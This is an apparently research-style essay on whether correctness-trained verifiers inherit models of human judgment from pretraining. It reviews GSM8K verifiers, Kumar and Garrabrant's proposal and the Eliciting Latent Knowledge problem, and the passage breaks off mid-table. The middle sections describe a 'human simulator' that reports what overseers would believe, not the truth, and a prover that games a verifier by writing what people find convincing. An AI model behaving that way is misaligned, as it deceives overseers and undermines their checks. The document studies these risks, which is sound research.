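# Does a Verifier Trained Only on Correctness Inherit a Model of Human Judgment from Pretraining?

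## Correctness-trained verifiers and the proposal to keep human models out

A learned verifier is a neural network that takes a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Developers use verifiers to choose among many candidate answers from a language model, and to supply the reward when they train such a model further. Most verifiers start out as language models, which are networks trained on a very large body of mostly human writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

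In the simplest case, engineers take a network pretrained on human text and train it further to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A program labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its final number with the known answer. This training includes no information about whether a reader found the solution clear or convincing. But the pretraining text included teachers marking homework, forum users correcting one another and people being confidently mistaken, and a network that predicts such text well has probably learned something about what people believe and will accept. Does that information survive the training on correctness, and does it affect the network's scores?

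One proposal in AI safety research is to build oversight that contains no model of people. A verifier trained only on correctness seems like a natural replacement for a human judge, unless it inherits a model of human judges from pretraining. Few researchers have tested directly whether it does, so most of the evidence comes from experiments run for other purposes.

### How a verifier is built

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out the method that most later work follows. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models and collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems with solutions that contractors wrote in ordinary language.

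They first trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the contractors' solutions, going over the training set only twice so that its outputs stayed varied. For each of about 7,500 training problems, they drew 100 solutions from the generator and labelled each one only by whether it reached the correct final answer. Then they trained a separate network, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution was correct. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, and the one with the highest verifier score becomes the answer. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

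The usual training loss, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, set it out, is the binary cross-entropy. For a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and a label $c$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), it comes to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c\,\log s_\theta(x,y) + (1-c)\,\log\big(1-s_\theta(x,y)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_\theta(x,y)}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $z$ for the raw number the network outputs, and $s$ for that number squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for a score of 0.9 is about 0.11 if the solution is correct and about 2.3 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between $s$ and $c$ instead, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. This is unsurprising because both losses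 are lowest when the score equals the true share of correct solutions among those the network cannot distinguish.

No term in the formula refers to a person, so an internal estimate of what people would accept can lower the loss only if it helps predict $c$.

The labels depend on people slightly more than this suggests. Contractors wrote the answer key for GSM8K and other contractors re-solved the problems. In a late check they still disagreed on 1.7% of them, so a few labels probably reflect human mistakes. The test also passes solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. Still, a correctness label differs from a person's approval because nobody rated the sampled solutions.

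Human labels are more tempting for verifiers that score each step of a solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled steps automatically. They had a model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A verifier trained on 860,000 of these samples scored 40.1 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, where the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. A verifier trained on about 264,000 samples with human step labels scored 56.5. Automatic labels are better at keeping human judgment out of training, but in this comparison they produced a verifier that was worse at locating errors.

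Full proofs have no final number to check, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had mathematicians score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 under a written rubric, then rewarded the verifier for coming close to those scores. Because the verifier was trained to predict expert scores, we should expect it to learn a model of the experts. Automated labels replaced the experts entirely only in the last two rounds. This verifier therefore falls outside the question here, though people may well describe it as trained on correctness.

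The word "verifier" can also mean a program or model that receives the reference answer and checks whether a solution's answer is equivalent to it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for instance, compares verifiers of this kind, which can produce correctness labels. The verifiers discussed here have to score a solution without seeing the reference answer.

### A number, a number with text, or a written verdict

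Designs differ in how much of the original language model they keep in service.

The simplest verifier design outputs only a number. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such verifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team took a language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single value. They then trained the network to score solutions with correct final answers above solutions with incorrect ones. The resulting model can no longer write text, but every layer below the new ones started training with the language model's weights unchanged.

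Cobbe and colleagues kept training the network to predict the contractors' solutions while it learned from the correctness labels. They mixed the two kinds of data equally, which meant repeating the human-written solutions 100 times. For the verifier's score, they reserved one token in the vocabulary and added only two parameters, one to shift that token's raw value and one to scale it. In a comparison run they dropped the text objective, and the verifier did worse. They explained that a better grasp of the language of solutions can only help a verifier tell good solutions from bad. The standard verifier in the founding paper therefore did not learn from correctness labels alone, because half of its training mix taught it to imitate how people write out arithmetic.

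Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues went further and added no special output at all. Their generative verifier reads the problem and the solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes":

$$s_\theta(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question})$$

Before fine-tuning, this score is a prediction of which word would come next in text after a question like this, so it already reflects whatever the network has learned about how people answer such questions. Training on labels then moves the prediction toward the truth. The basic loss is the next-token loss on "Yes" or "No", plus a weighted term for writing correct solutions.

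In a second version, the network writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict, so it needs example checks to learn from. For two tasks on strings of letters and words, a program could generate them. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, write the checks, using a prompt that began by telling it that it was a math teacher. They also showed it a solution that reached the right answer, and kept only the checks whose verdict matched the label. The verifier therefore learned to imitate the wording of a language model prompted to act as a human marker. That wording carries much more information than the one bit per solution that a label provides, and some of that information plausibly concerns how people judge.

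*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to get written verdicts without such examples. The model writes its own judgment of a solution, and a simple rule rewards it when the judgment agrees with the binary label. As in the plain scalar design, the training signal comes only from that label. How the model reasons before reaching its verdict depends on its starting weights and on whatever the reward happens to reinforce.

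Verifiers that kept more of the language model performed better. The one-token generative verifier did about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better, and having the verifier write out its checks brought a larger gain. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier picked among 16 solutions per problem, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. A developer who wanted a verifier with as little human material as possible would probably get the weaker design.

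### Where the weights start

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens until the network predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a much smaller and more specific dataset. The weights at the start of a stage are its initialization, and in modern practice almost every stage starts from weights that an earlier stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining, the model goes through a second round of text prediction, fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. A verifier can be trained from the weights at any of these points.

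The choice of starting language model can matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit differences in values from the language models they start from, although those reward models learned from preferences rather than correctness.

A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, is a less clean starting point than it used to be. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining data and then 100 billion tokens of selected data, into which the developers deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare for later stages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that one cannot rule out that the training data of recent base models such as Llama included other language models' outputs. If developers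 had already tuned those other models to please people, the base model may pick up some of that tuning from their outputs.

Mathematics-tuned models are trained further to predict mathematical text. Yang and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5-Math base models started from the general Qwen2.5 base models and trained on more than a trillion tokens of such text. An instruction-tuned model wrote part of this corpus. For the previous version of the corpus, a small instruction-tuned model also graded candidate documents for quality, and those with higher scores got priority. So a language model's standard for good mathematical writing shaped the data before anyone trained a verifier.

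A verifier can also start from an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chat assistants. Developers usually fine-tune these models on example answers and then on pairs of responses where a person, or a model standing in for one, has picked the better response. The verifier may see only correctness labels in its own final stage of training, but it has not been trained only on correctness, because earlier tuning trained the same weights on what people approve of. If the verifier contains a model of human judgment, that alone doesn't show whether the model came from pretraining or preference tuning.

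The word "Instruct" in a model's name doesn't establish that it was trained on human preferences either. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues started their step-level verifiers from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. Yang and colleagues describe that model's mathematical post-training as relying on final answers and a reward model fitted to final answers, and they don't mention human ratings. Human preferences could still have entered through training text written by other instruction-tuned models, so finding out what a verifier has learned from requires tracing the training of its starting model and of any models that wrote its data.

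By this standard, the GPT-3 verifiers of 2021 are among the better test cases. They were built from pretrained models that had been briefly trained to imitate contractors, and Cobbe and colleagues mention no preference stage. A scalar verifier trained directly from a base model with a published corpus would be better still.

### The 2019 proposal

The idea of doing without human models predates the GSM8K verifiers. Much work on the safety of highly capable AI had aimed to have systems learn what people want from what people say, do and approve of. In a 2019 post called *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers affiliated with DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for more work on approaches that would succeed without such learning.

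Their broad definition of a human model covers any model grounded in expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, or in the processes that generate those expressions. It also includes attempts to model or imitate other parts of human thinking, even when nobody is trying to capture preferences. They distinguished what people actually want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, which include approving of an outcome or finding that it looks good. They grouped human models with the procedures. Their example is a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. For a verifier, the counterpart would be a model of whether a person checking a solution would accept it, which can differ from whether the solution is correct.

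Proponents of keeping human models out of AI systems gave four reasons. If a system models humans, human checks of its output become less independent and bugs become more dangerous. The system might also simulate beings whose suffering matters morally, and it might produce unplanned agents inside itself.

Kumar and Garrabrant listed several safety schemes with human judgment built in, among them debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. They suggested in passing that some technical results from these schemes might carry over if the source of human feedback were "replaced with a purely algorithmic, independent system". They did not specify that system or mention learned verifiers. A correctness-trained verifier is a natural candidate, since it does a judge's job and its labels come from an algorithm. The prover-verifier game is already close to this arrangement.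 In it, a model that writes solutions (the prover) trains against a learned verifier, as in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

It is much less clear whether a pretrained verifier counts as "independent". The post suggests that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Nearly every verifier in use today belongs to the second group. The post also concedes that even abstract puzzles leak some information about their designers, so it was probably never possible to exclude all information about humans.

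### What it would mean for a verifier to contain a human model

The definition covers at least two different findings about a network. A stored human model is information about people's beliefs, preferences or approval that someone can read out of the network, whether or not it affects the output. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations. If a probe can predict from a verifier's activations which solutions people would accept, and does so better than correctness alone would allow, the verifier stores a human model.

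If a verifier uses a model of human judgment, that model affects its scores. Showing this requires altering or erasing the information inside the network while holding the solution fixed, then checking whether the score changes. The difference between storing this information and using it matters a good deal for the 2019 proposal, because a human judge's blind spots can affect the verdict only through information the verifier uses. Unused information still matters somewhat, since a bug or further training might cause the verifier to use it.

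Both findings require access to the network's insides. Shared errors can be measured from the outside. They are agreement between the verifier's verdicts and human verdicts beyond what the correctness of the solutions explains. Plain agreement is no guide here. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other, will agree on 82% of cases simply because both track the truth. Kumar and Garrabrant framed their worry about audits as mutual information between a system's outputs and human judgment, and that quantity has the same defect, since it is high for any accurate verifier with competent human checkers. The remedy is to hold correctness fixed. Let $V$ be the verifier's verdict (accept or reject), $H$ the human verdict and $C$ whether the solution is correct. The quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information

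$$I(V;H\mid C)=\sum_{c}p(c)\sum_{v,h}p(v,h\mid c)\,\log_2\frac{p(v,h\mid c)}{p(v\mid c)\,p(h\mid c)}$$

The formula measures how much you can learn about the human's verdict from the verifier's when you already know whether the solution is correct. It is zero if you can learn nothing. Anyone who knows $C$ and $V$ also knows whether the verifier erred, so the formula measures how strongly the verifier's mistakes are associated with the human's. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains this step for groups of language models.

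If people and the verifier each accept 20 of 100 incorrect solutions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accept about 4 of the same solutions. If they both accept 15 of the same solutions, the verifier's verdict on an incorrect solution provides about 0.29 bits of information about the human's verdict, out of the 0.72 bits needed to determine it. If half of all solutions are incorrect, and the verdicts on correct ones are unrelated, $I(V;H\mid C)$ is about 0.14 bits.

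The measure was used earlier for image classifiers. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) computed it for classifiers and people labelling the same pictures. It was close to zero on small, ordinary photographs, between 0.03 and 0.04 bits. On pictures distorted with noise, it rose with the amount of noise, from about 0.12 to as much as 0.36 bits. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) similarly argues that assuming people and the model make unrelated mistakes is plausible on easy cases but fails where they share systematic weaknesses.

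These image networks had no pretraining on text, so a model of human judges is unlikely to explain the overlap. Badly distorted pictures are hard for both people and networks. Similarly, a person and a network may both miss a single slip in the middle of a long arithmetic solution for unrelated reasons. A positive value for a single verifier is therefore weak evidence that it has a model of human judgment. It would be more informative to compare verifiers that were trained on the same labels and reached similar accuracy but started from different weights. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a related measure of how much the mistakes of two language models overlap, corrected for chance agreement.

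The measure can mislead in two ways. First, $C$ may record only whether the final answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues printed an example of a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer, to which the verifier gave a low score. A careful person would mark it down too, and this would count as a shared error even though both verdicts were sensible. Second, mutual information has no sign. If the training set is full of wrong solutions that people find convincing, a verifier could lower its loss by using a model of human judgment to mark down whatever people would readily accept. Its verdicts would then move away from theirs, but $I(V;H\mid C)$ would still be positive. Only the raw counts show whether the verifier and people make the same mistakes or opposite ones.

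## Starting weights or training labels: two views of what the verifier models

Two arguments in AI safety research lead to different guesses about a verifier trained only on correctness. In the first, the starting weights matter most, because a network that learned from human writing already has a model of humans, and later training on neutral labels probably won't remove it. In the second, the task and the feedback matter most, so a network trained to mark arithmetic against an answer key would gain little from modeling people.

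Neither side was discussing a language model fine-tuned on correctness labels. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about hypothetical systems with general, human-level ability. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, were considering a network that answers questions about what a camera shows. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who supplied most of the second view, was comparing whole research programmes. Applying their arguments to verifiers takes extra steps, some of which could fail.

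### The case that the weights bring the human model in

*Thoughts on Human Models* contrasts two sources of training data, a procedurally generated world and human text, and the contrast doesn't involve labels. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that, to the extent human modelling is a bad idea, it is best to do none at all, so designers should decide early whether to do it. On that reasoning, a developer who pretrains on the web has already chosen to model humans, and labels free of human judgment come too late to reverse that choice.

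They also gave a reason why human skill and human preferences might be hard to separate. Some aspects of human thinking may be worth copying because they improve performance, and those aspects may also carry a lot of information about preferences. The ability to follow a worked solution seems like a good example, because a verifier gets it from text in which people explain, hesitate, approve and complain.

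By 2021 Garrabrant cared mainly about what was inside the system. In a recorded conversation that February, Shah talked about whether a training scheme gives a system an incentive to model humans, and Garrabrant found the word "incentive" distracting. He wanted to know whether the system was modelling humans at all, partly because he expected overseers to have great trouble telling harmless human modelling from manipulation. His framing fits the first view well, because incentives depend on the current training objective, while a network can retain information from an earlier one. A verifier may therefore contain a model of people even if its current training gives it no reason to model them.

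Garrabrant wasn't too worried about information about humans that leaks into a system because its designers took inspiration from how people reason. He also considered that people might have some core ability to make decisions that isn't specific to humans, although they can't write it down as code. A system could learn that ability from people without learning much about them. If checking a sum is like this, a verifier might inherit the skill from human text in the same way.

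He was unsure whether such a core exists. Donald Hobson, a participant in the discussion that followed, objected that even people who are only solving equations would leak other information through side channels. His objection seems too mild for web text, where equations are mixed in with everything else people write.

### Why a network might use the model it has

The argument so far is about whether a network stores a human model. The Alignment Research Center's work adds a reason for a network to *use* one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes the first part of a camera's video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. To do this well, it has to predict what will happen in the room, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera.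 The developers then add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

Two quite different reporters would do well in that training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
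- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief swaps the camera feed for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. But the two give the same answer on every training question that people answer correctly, so the labels can't distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to find.

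*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (Christiano, 2021) explains why a network might learn the simulator rather than the translator. If the network's model of the world already includes people in enough detail to predict what they would say, the simulator needs only a pointer to the part that models them, while the translator needs a large set of rules connecting the network's internal terms to human language. For illustration, Christiano made up figures of a trillion bits for the world model, which both share, plus 1,000 bits for the simulator or 10,000 for the translator. If each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, the simulator starts out $2^{9000}$ times as probable as the translator, so a modest difference in length can create an overwhelming preference.

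The same post suggests thinking of gradient descent, the usual training method, as a search for weights that fit the data and stay near the starting point. In symbols, this is roughly

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the labels, $\theta_0$ is the initialization, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance from it counts. Christiano used the idea for a different purpose, but it gives the first view a fairly exact form. If $\theta_0$ is random, a network has to build a human model from nothing and move a long way to do it. If $\theta_0$ comes from pretraining, the model is already there, and the network pays only for connecting it to the score.

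The formula also covers a model of human judgment that the verifier doesn't use. Deleting that model would move the weights away from their starting values without lowering the loss, so it remains in the best fit. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and a long run can overwrite the model even if that doesn't lower the loss.

Christiano and colleagues thought this kind of reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together, but they left it to an appendix. They did not treat it as their main problem because a reporter might also build a human model by itself, and preventing reuse would not stop that. For verifiers, reuse is probably the more important problem. Correctness labels contain so little information about people that a network could hardly build a human model from them, whereas a pretrained verifier starts with one.

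### What correct labels change

In the verifier version of this argument, the language model corresponds to the predictor and the score corresponds to the reporter. The direct translator becomes a verifier that outputs the probability that a solution is correct, and the human simulator becomes one that outputs the probability that a person would accept it. One large difference is that the verifier learns from an answer key, whereas the reporter in the vault example learns from people's answers.

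Suppose a person would judge 95 of 100 solutions correctly and misjudge 5. A truthful verifier assigns 99% probability to the correct verdict on every solution, while a simulator assigns 99% to the person's verdict. Under cross-entropy, the loss on a solution is about 0.01 if the verdict given 99% matches the label and about 4.6 if it doesn't. On correctness labels, the truthful verifier has an average loss of 0.01 and the simulator 0.24, almost all of it from the 5 solutions that the person misjudges. Lowering the simulator's confidence would reduce its average loss to about 0.20 at best.

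If the labels were the person's own verdicts, the two losses would swap and training would favour the simulator. If the person would judge all 100 solutions correctly, both verifiers would have an average loss of 0.01, and the correctness labels would not distinguish them.

Correct labels penalize a simulator of human judgment only where that judgment is wrong. Christiano and colleagues concluded that ground-truth labels would help in situations that fool a human observer. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* similarly proposes adding cases, perhaps a tenth as many as the ordinary ones, where a careful labelling process catches the mistakes of a simpler one. This suggests that the choice of a verifier's training problems matters, as well as the source of its labels. A set with many wrong solutions that people find convincing should discourage simulation a good deal, whereas a set of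 obviously right and obviously wrong solutions would hardly discourage it.

Christiano and colleagues considered labels from someone who had set up the tampering and so knew the truth. They found that a better simulator of a human observer could still fit those labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. An ordinary observer might consider three of them, but the network could simulate an observer who checks all hundred. This simulator gets every training case right and fails only when an attack depends on something outside human understanding.

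The corresponding verifier would simulate an ideally patient marker. Such a marker never makes mistakes in school arithmetic, so no correctness label could reveal the simulation. This may not be a problem, because although the verifier would have a human model by almost any definition, it wouldn't make the slips that make human checks unreliable. The simulation is more worrying in fields where a solution can fail for reasons that no human checker would understand.

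Labels can also contain human mistakes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that if training needs 10,000 examples, an error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. The contractors who checked GSM8K disagreed on 1.7% of problems. If each disagreement meant a wrong answer key and the rate held across the training set, about 13,000 of the 750,000 labelled solutions would come from problems with a wrong key. That is far above the tolerable rate, but random errors don't help a simulator. According to the discussion under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), the danger comes from *predictable* errors. Typing mistakes generally aren't predictable, though a contractor's misreading of an ambiguous question might be.

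According to the same discussion, a correct answer in ordinary language can be worded in many ways, and a network needs a fairly good understanding of how people think to produce the wording a person would choose. This applies to a verifier that learns to write out checks by imitating examples, but not to one that outputs only a number.

An actual verifier probably falls somewhere between a pure simulator of human judgment and a pure truth-tracker. When its own checking is inconclusive, the fact that a competent person would accept a solution is decent evidence that the solution is correct, so training on correctness labels would reward the network for giving that evidence some weight. The reward should shrink as the network gets better at checking, because the person's likely verdict adds less information. If this is right, a weak verifier would rely on its model of human judgment more than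 a strong one would, even with the same starting weights and labels.

### The case that the task and the labels decide

In the 2021 conversation, Shah suggested rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that the rating depends mainly on what the system's developers are trying to get it to do, and much less on the source of the training feedback.

Shah's test case was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AI systems to learn from human experts assisted by AI. He thought developers could use it to build an extremely capable physics system that knew rather little about humans, even though humans supplied the feedback. A system for sales or marketing would be different because its job is to predict customers. He also cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can do superhuman scientific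 work without humans in the training process.

Taken at face value, this supports the proposal for correctness-trained verifiers less than it first appears to. If the source of the feedback hardly matters, then replacing human markers with an answer key hardly matters either. Both verifiers would do little human modelling because both mark arithmetic.

Garrabrant disagreed. In iterated distillation and amplification, people oversee the work as well as do it, and he thought the oversight would capture "the richness of being human" even where the task did not. Shah restated the objection as a distinction between feedback on results and feedback on process, meaning how the system reached its results. He argued that feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans, but that feedback on process has no correct standard independent of humans, so it contains a lot of information about people,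 which the system will learn.

Shah accepted that this counted against his opening position. He guessed that process feedback might increase the human information tenfold for a physics task, though he said he had made up the number. For sales or marketing, the increase might be 1%, because the task already requires so much human information. Near the end, he said he hadn't appreciated the point beforehand and had begun with a stronger claim.

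Correctness labels are almost purely feedback on results, so they are the best case for this view. When they come from an answer key, training on them adds almost no new information about people. Shah described something similar when he said one could replace the human with an automated reward function that evaluates only results. He and Garrabrant agreed that this would lose much of the point of schemes like debate. Garrabrant wouldn't call the result "debate", and Shah compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. But someone who wants an overseer without a human model might be glad to remove the human.

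Several of the verifiers that developers have built depart from this ideal. Cobbe and colleagues kept training their verifier to imitate contractors' solutions, which teaches process. Verifiers that imitate written checks also get process feedback. The automatic step labels that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used turn results into feedback on process without asking a person, so they are at least a partial exception to Shah's claim that process feedback must depend on people.

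A larger gap in the argument is that AlphaFold and AlphaZero did not start from a language model. A pretrained verifier was first trained to predict what people write, which must be near the top of Shah's scale, and then to mark arithmetic, which is near the bottom. His principle clearly applies to either task alone but doesn't cover the sequence. Someone on Shah's side could argue that the last task determines the outcome if training goes on long enough. Someone on Garrabrant's side could accept the principle completely and apply it to pretraining.

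The conversation contains only a few remarks about pretraining, and none settles this question. An audience member asked how anyone would build a system that doesn't model humans, when the normal method is to feed something like all the videos on YouTube to a neural network. Garrabrant gave a Go program as an example, and suggested that something similar to self-play might work for physics or mathematics. Shah added that this would have to happen in a simulated environment. Both were thinking of systems that avoid human data from the start, and didn't consider one that learns from human data first and then trains on something else.

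Another participant said that a prompt can make GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, imitate any kind of person. Hobson doubted that picking the person was so easy. If the participant was even partly right, a base model can predict many kinds of human judge, not just one, from a strict examiner to a careless reader. Fine-tuning might draw on any of them or on none.

Shah also said he would probably bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning in general without it learning from people, because learning from humans seemed to him much easier than running something like evolution again. If he is right, the most capable verifiers will continue to start from human text, so developers will nearly always apply feedback on results to a network that has already learned about people.

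### Accepting human models and managing them

Shah had given a more practical objection in 2019, in a comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*. He mostly accepted its reasoning but thought researchers should expect AI systems to contain human models and work out how to deal with them. He argued that each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the things a system could do. The most useful systems acquire many such bits and interpret them correctly, and so understand people very well, if only implicitly. Avoiding human models would therefore make a system much less useful. He thought developers could accept that only in unusual circumstances, such as very strong global coordination or one developer being far ahead of the rest. In 2021 he said he still stood by his comments.

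The bits argument is weaker for a verifier of arithmetic than for a general assistant. Specifying the right answer to a word problem takes very little information about human wishes, much less than specifying whether a computer program does what its user had in mind. We should expect the disadvantage of leaving out human models to grow as developers extend verifiers from arithmetic to judging such programs.

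Another commenter doubted that anyone could avoid human models, because nearly every practical set of concepts is implicitly human. On this view, developers who reduce the total amount of human modelling may be left with modelling that is mostly implicit and hard to understand. The reply was that the aim had always been to avoid particular hazards, such as a system concluding that its designer probably has a very small working memory, rather than to eliminate human modelling entirely.

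That is a sensible standard for verifiers. Familiarity with the equals sign comes from humans and is harmless, but an estimate that most readers will have stopped following by the ninth step could do harm. The warning about implicit models applies here too. Replacing human ratings with an answer key removes the human model that developers put in on purpose, but leaves whatever came from pretraining, which nobody designed.

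Christiano gives the first view its strongest support, but his practical conclusion was close to Shah's. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (Christiano, 2021) asks whether hiding information about humans from an AI system would stop it from becoming a human simulator, and links the idea to Kumar and Garrabrant's post. A system that knew nothing about humans would have no model of them to reuse. But some leakage seemed inevitable to him, since human artifacts reveal how people think and which concepts they find natural. He also disliked relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system, which he called "security through obscurity". He preferred methods that would still work if the system had a good model of humans.

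In his setting, hiding information would not have been enough to keep a model from learning how people see the world, because training on their answers could by itself reveal this. Training on correctness labels comes much closer to preventing it, so his pessimism applies only partly to verifiers.

### Where the views part

Little dispute remains about what the network stores when fine-tuning begins. Shah's principle, applied to the task of predicting human text, supports the same conclusion as Kumar and Garrabrant's. Measuring what the network stores is harder. Garrabrant had spoken of mutual information between a system and humans, and Hobson replied that this would have to be conditional on physics and other background facts. His objection resembles the reason for holding correctness fixed when measuring shared errors. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was the wrong measure.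 He wanted something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet.

The discussion under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* raises the further problem that mutual information needs a quantity that varies, and nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. A probe on a verifier avoids this problem because human verdicts vary from one solution to the next, but the test should also control for background facts such as length and difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related idea for recognizing human simulators, which is to use an auxiliary model to try to predict the human's behaviour from the reporter's activations.

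The two views disagree first about whether a model of human judgment survives fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly leaves the weights near their starting point, that model should last even when it is useless for the new task. If the last task dominates, it should fade as training on correctness goes on. Experiments on what fine-tuning does to existing features provide direct evidence on this, and the length of training may matter as much as the kind of label.

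The views differ most over what the verifier uses. Reusing a model of human judgment from pretraining takes little further training, so the first view predicts that this model will affect scores wherever the labels fail to penalize it, most of all on problems unlike those in training. The second predicts that it will affect scores only as far as it helps predict correctness, which for arithmetic should be very little. Comparing verifiers with the same labels but different starting weights would help test these predictions, particularly on wrong solutions that people tend to accept. Researchers could also use the same starting weights and vary how many such solutions the training set contains.

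The last difference is in how a human model inside a verifier could lead to manipulation. Garrabrant worried about manipulation by systems that act on the world, but a verifier that outputs one number has almost no way to manipulate anyone directly. Its influence comes through the prover that trains against it. The prover could earn reward by writing what people would believe, but only if the human model affects the verifier's scores.

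## What pretraining teaches a network about how people judge

Both views assume that a network has some model of people before verifier training begins. Experiments can test this assumption, and they can also test whether the network represents what people believe separately from what is true, which neither side examined. If it does, training on correctness labels could in principle build the score from the information about truth alone. If the network has only a general sense of what sounds right, training has no separate information about truth to use, at least at the start.

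The relevant experiments used short stories about characters with mistaken beliefs, lists of true and false statements, and economic games, so applying their results to a person marking a solution requires some extrapolation.

### What a probe can show

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe takes one of these lists, $x$, and computes

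$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, then measure accuracy on examples they held back. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving $x$ along it raises the probe's output. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

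The network may still not use this information. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compares fine-tuned language models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Probes could decode the models' beliefs from roughly layers 15 to 25 onward, but larger errors in the decoded beliefs were not associated with larger errors in the models' choices.

A probe can also pick up something that merely correlates with its target. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) recount in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that probes earlier researchers had trained to detect truthfulness also tracked sentence length and word frequency.

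The stronger test is to push the activations along a direction, or erase what lies along it, and see whether the output changes.

### What a character believes and what is so

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs inside the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and labeled whether Noor believes it and whether an all-knowing observer would.

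They fitted separate probes to each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Many heads encoded the observer's belief accurately. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out examples. Some heads encoded both beliefs well enough for a single probe to tell all four combinations apart.

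Zhu and colleagues then asked Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, what the characters believed. While the models answered, the researchers pushed the most informative heads toward "the character believes this and the observer does not". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
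| Mistral, unchanged | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, pushed | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, pushed | 63 | 74 | 38 |

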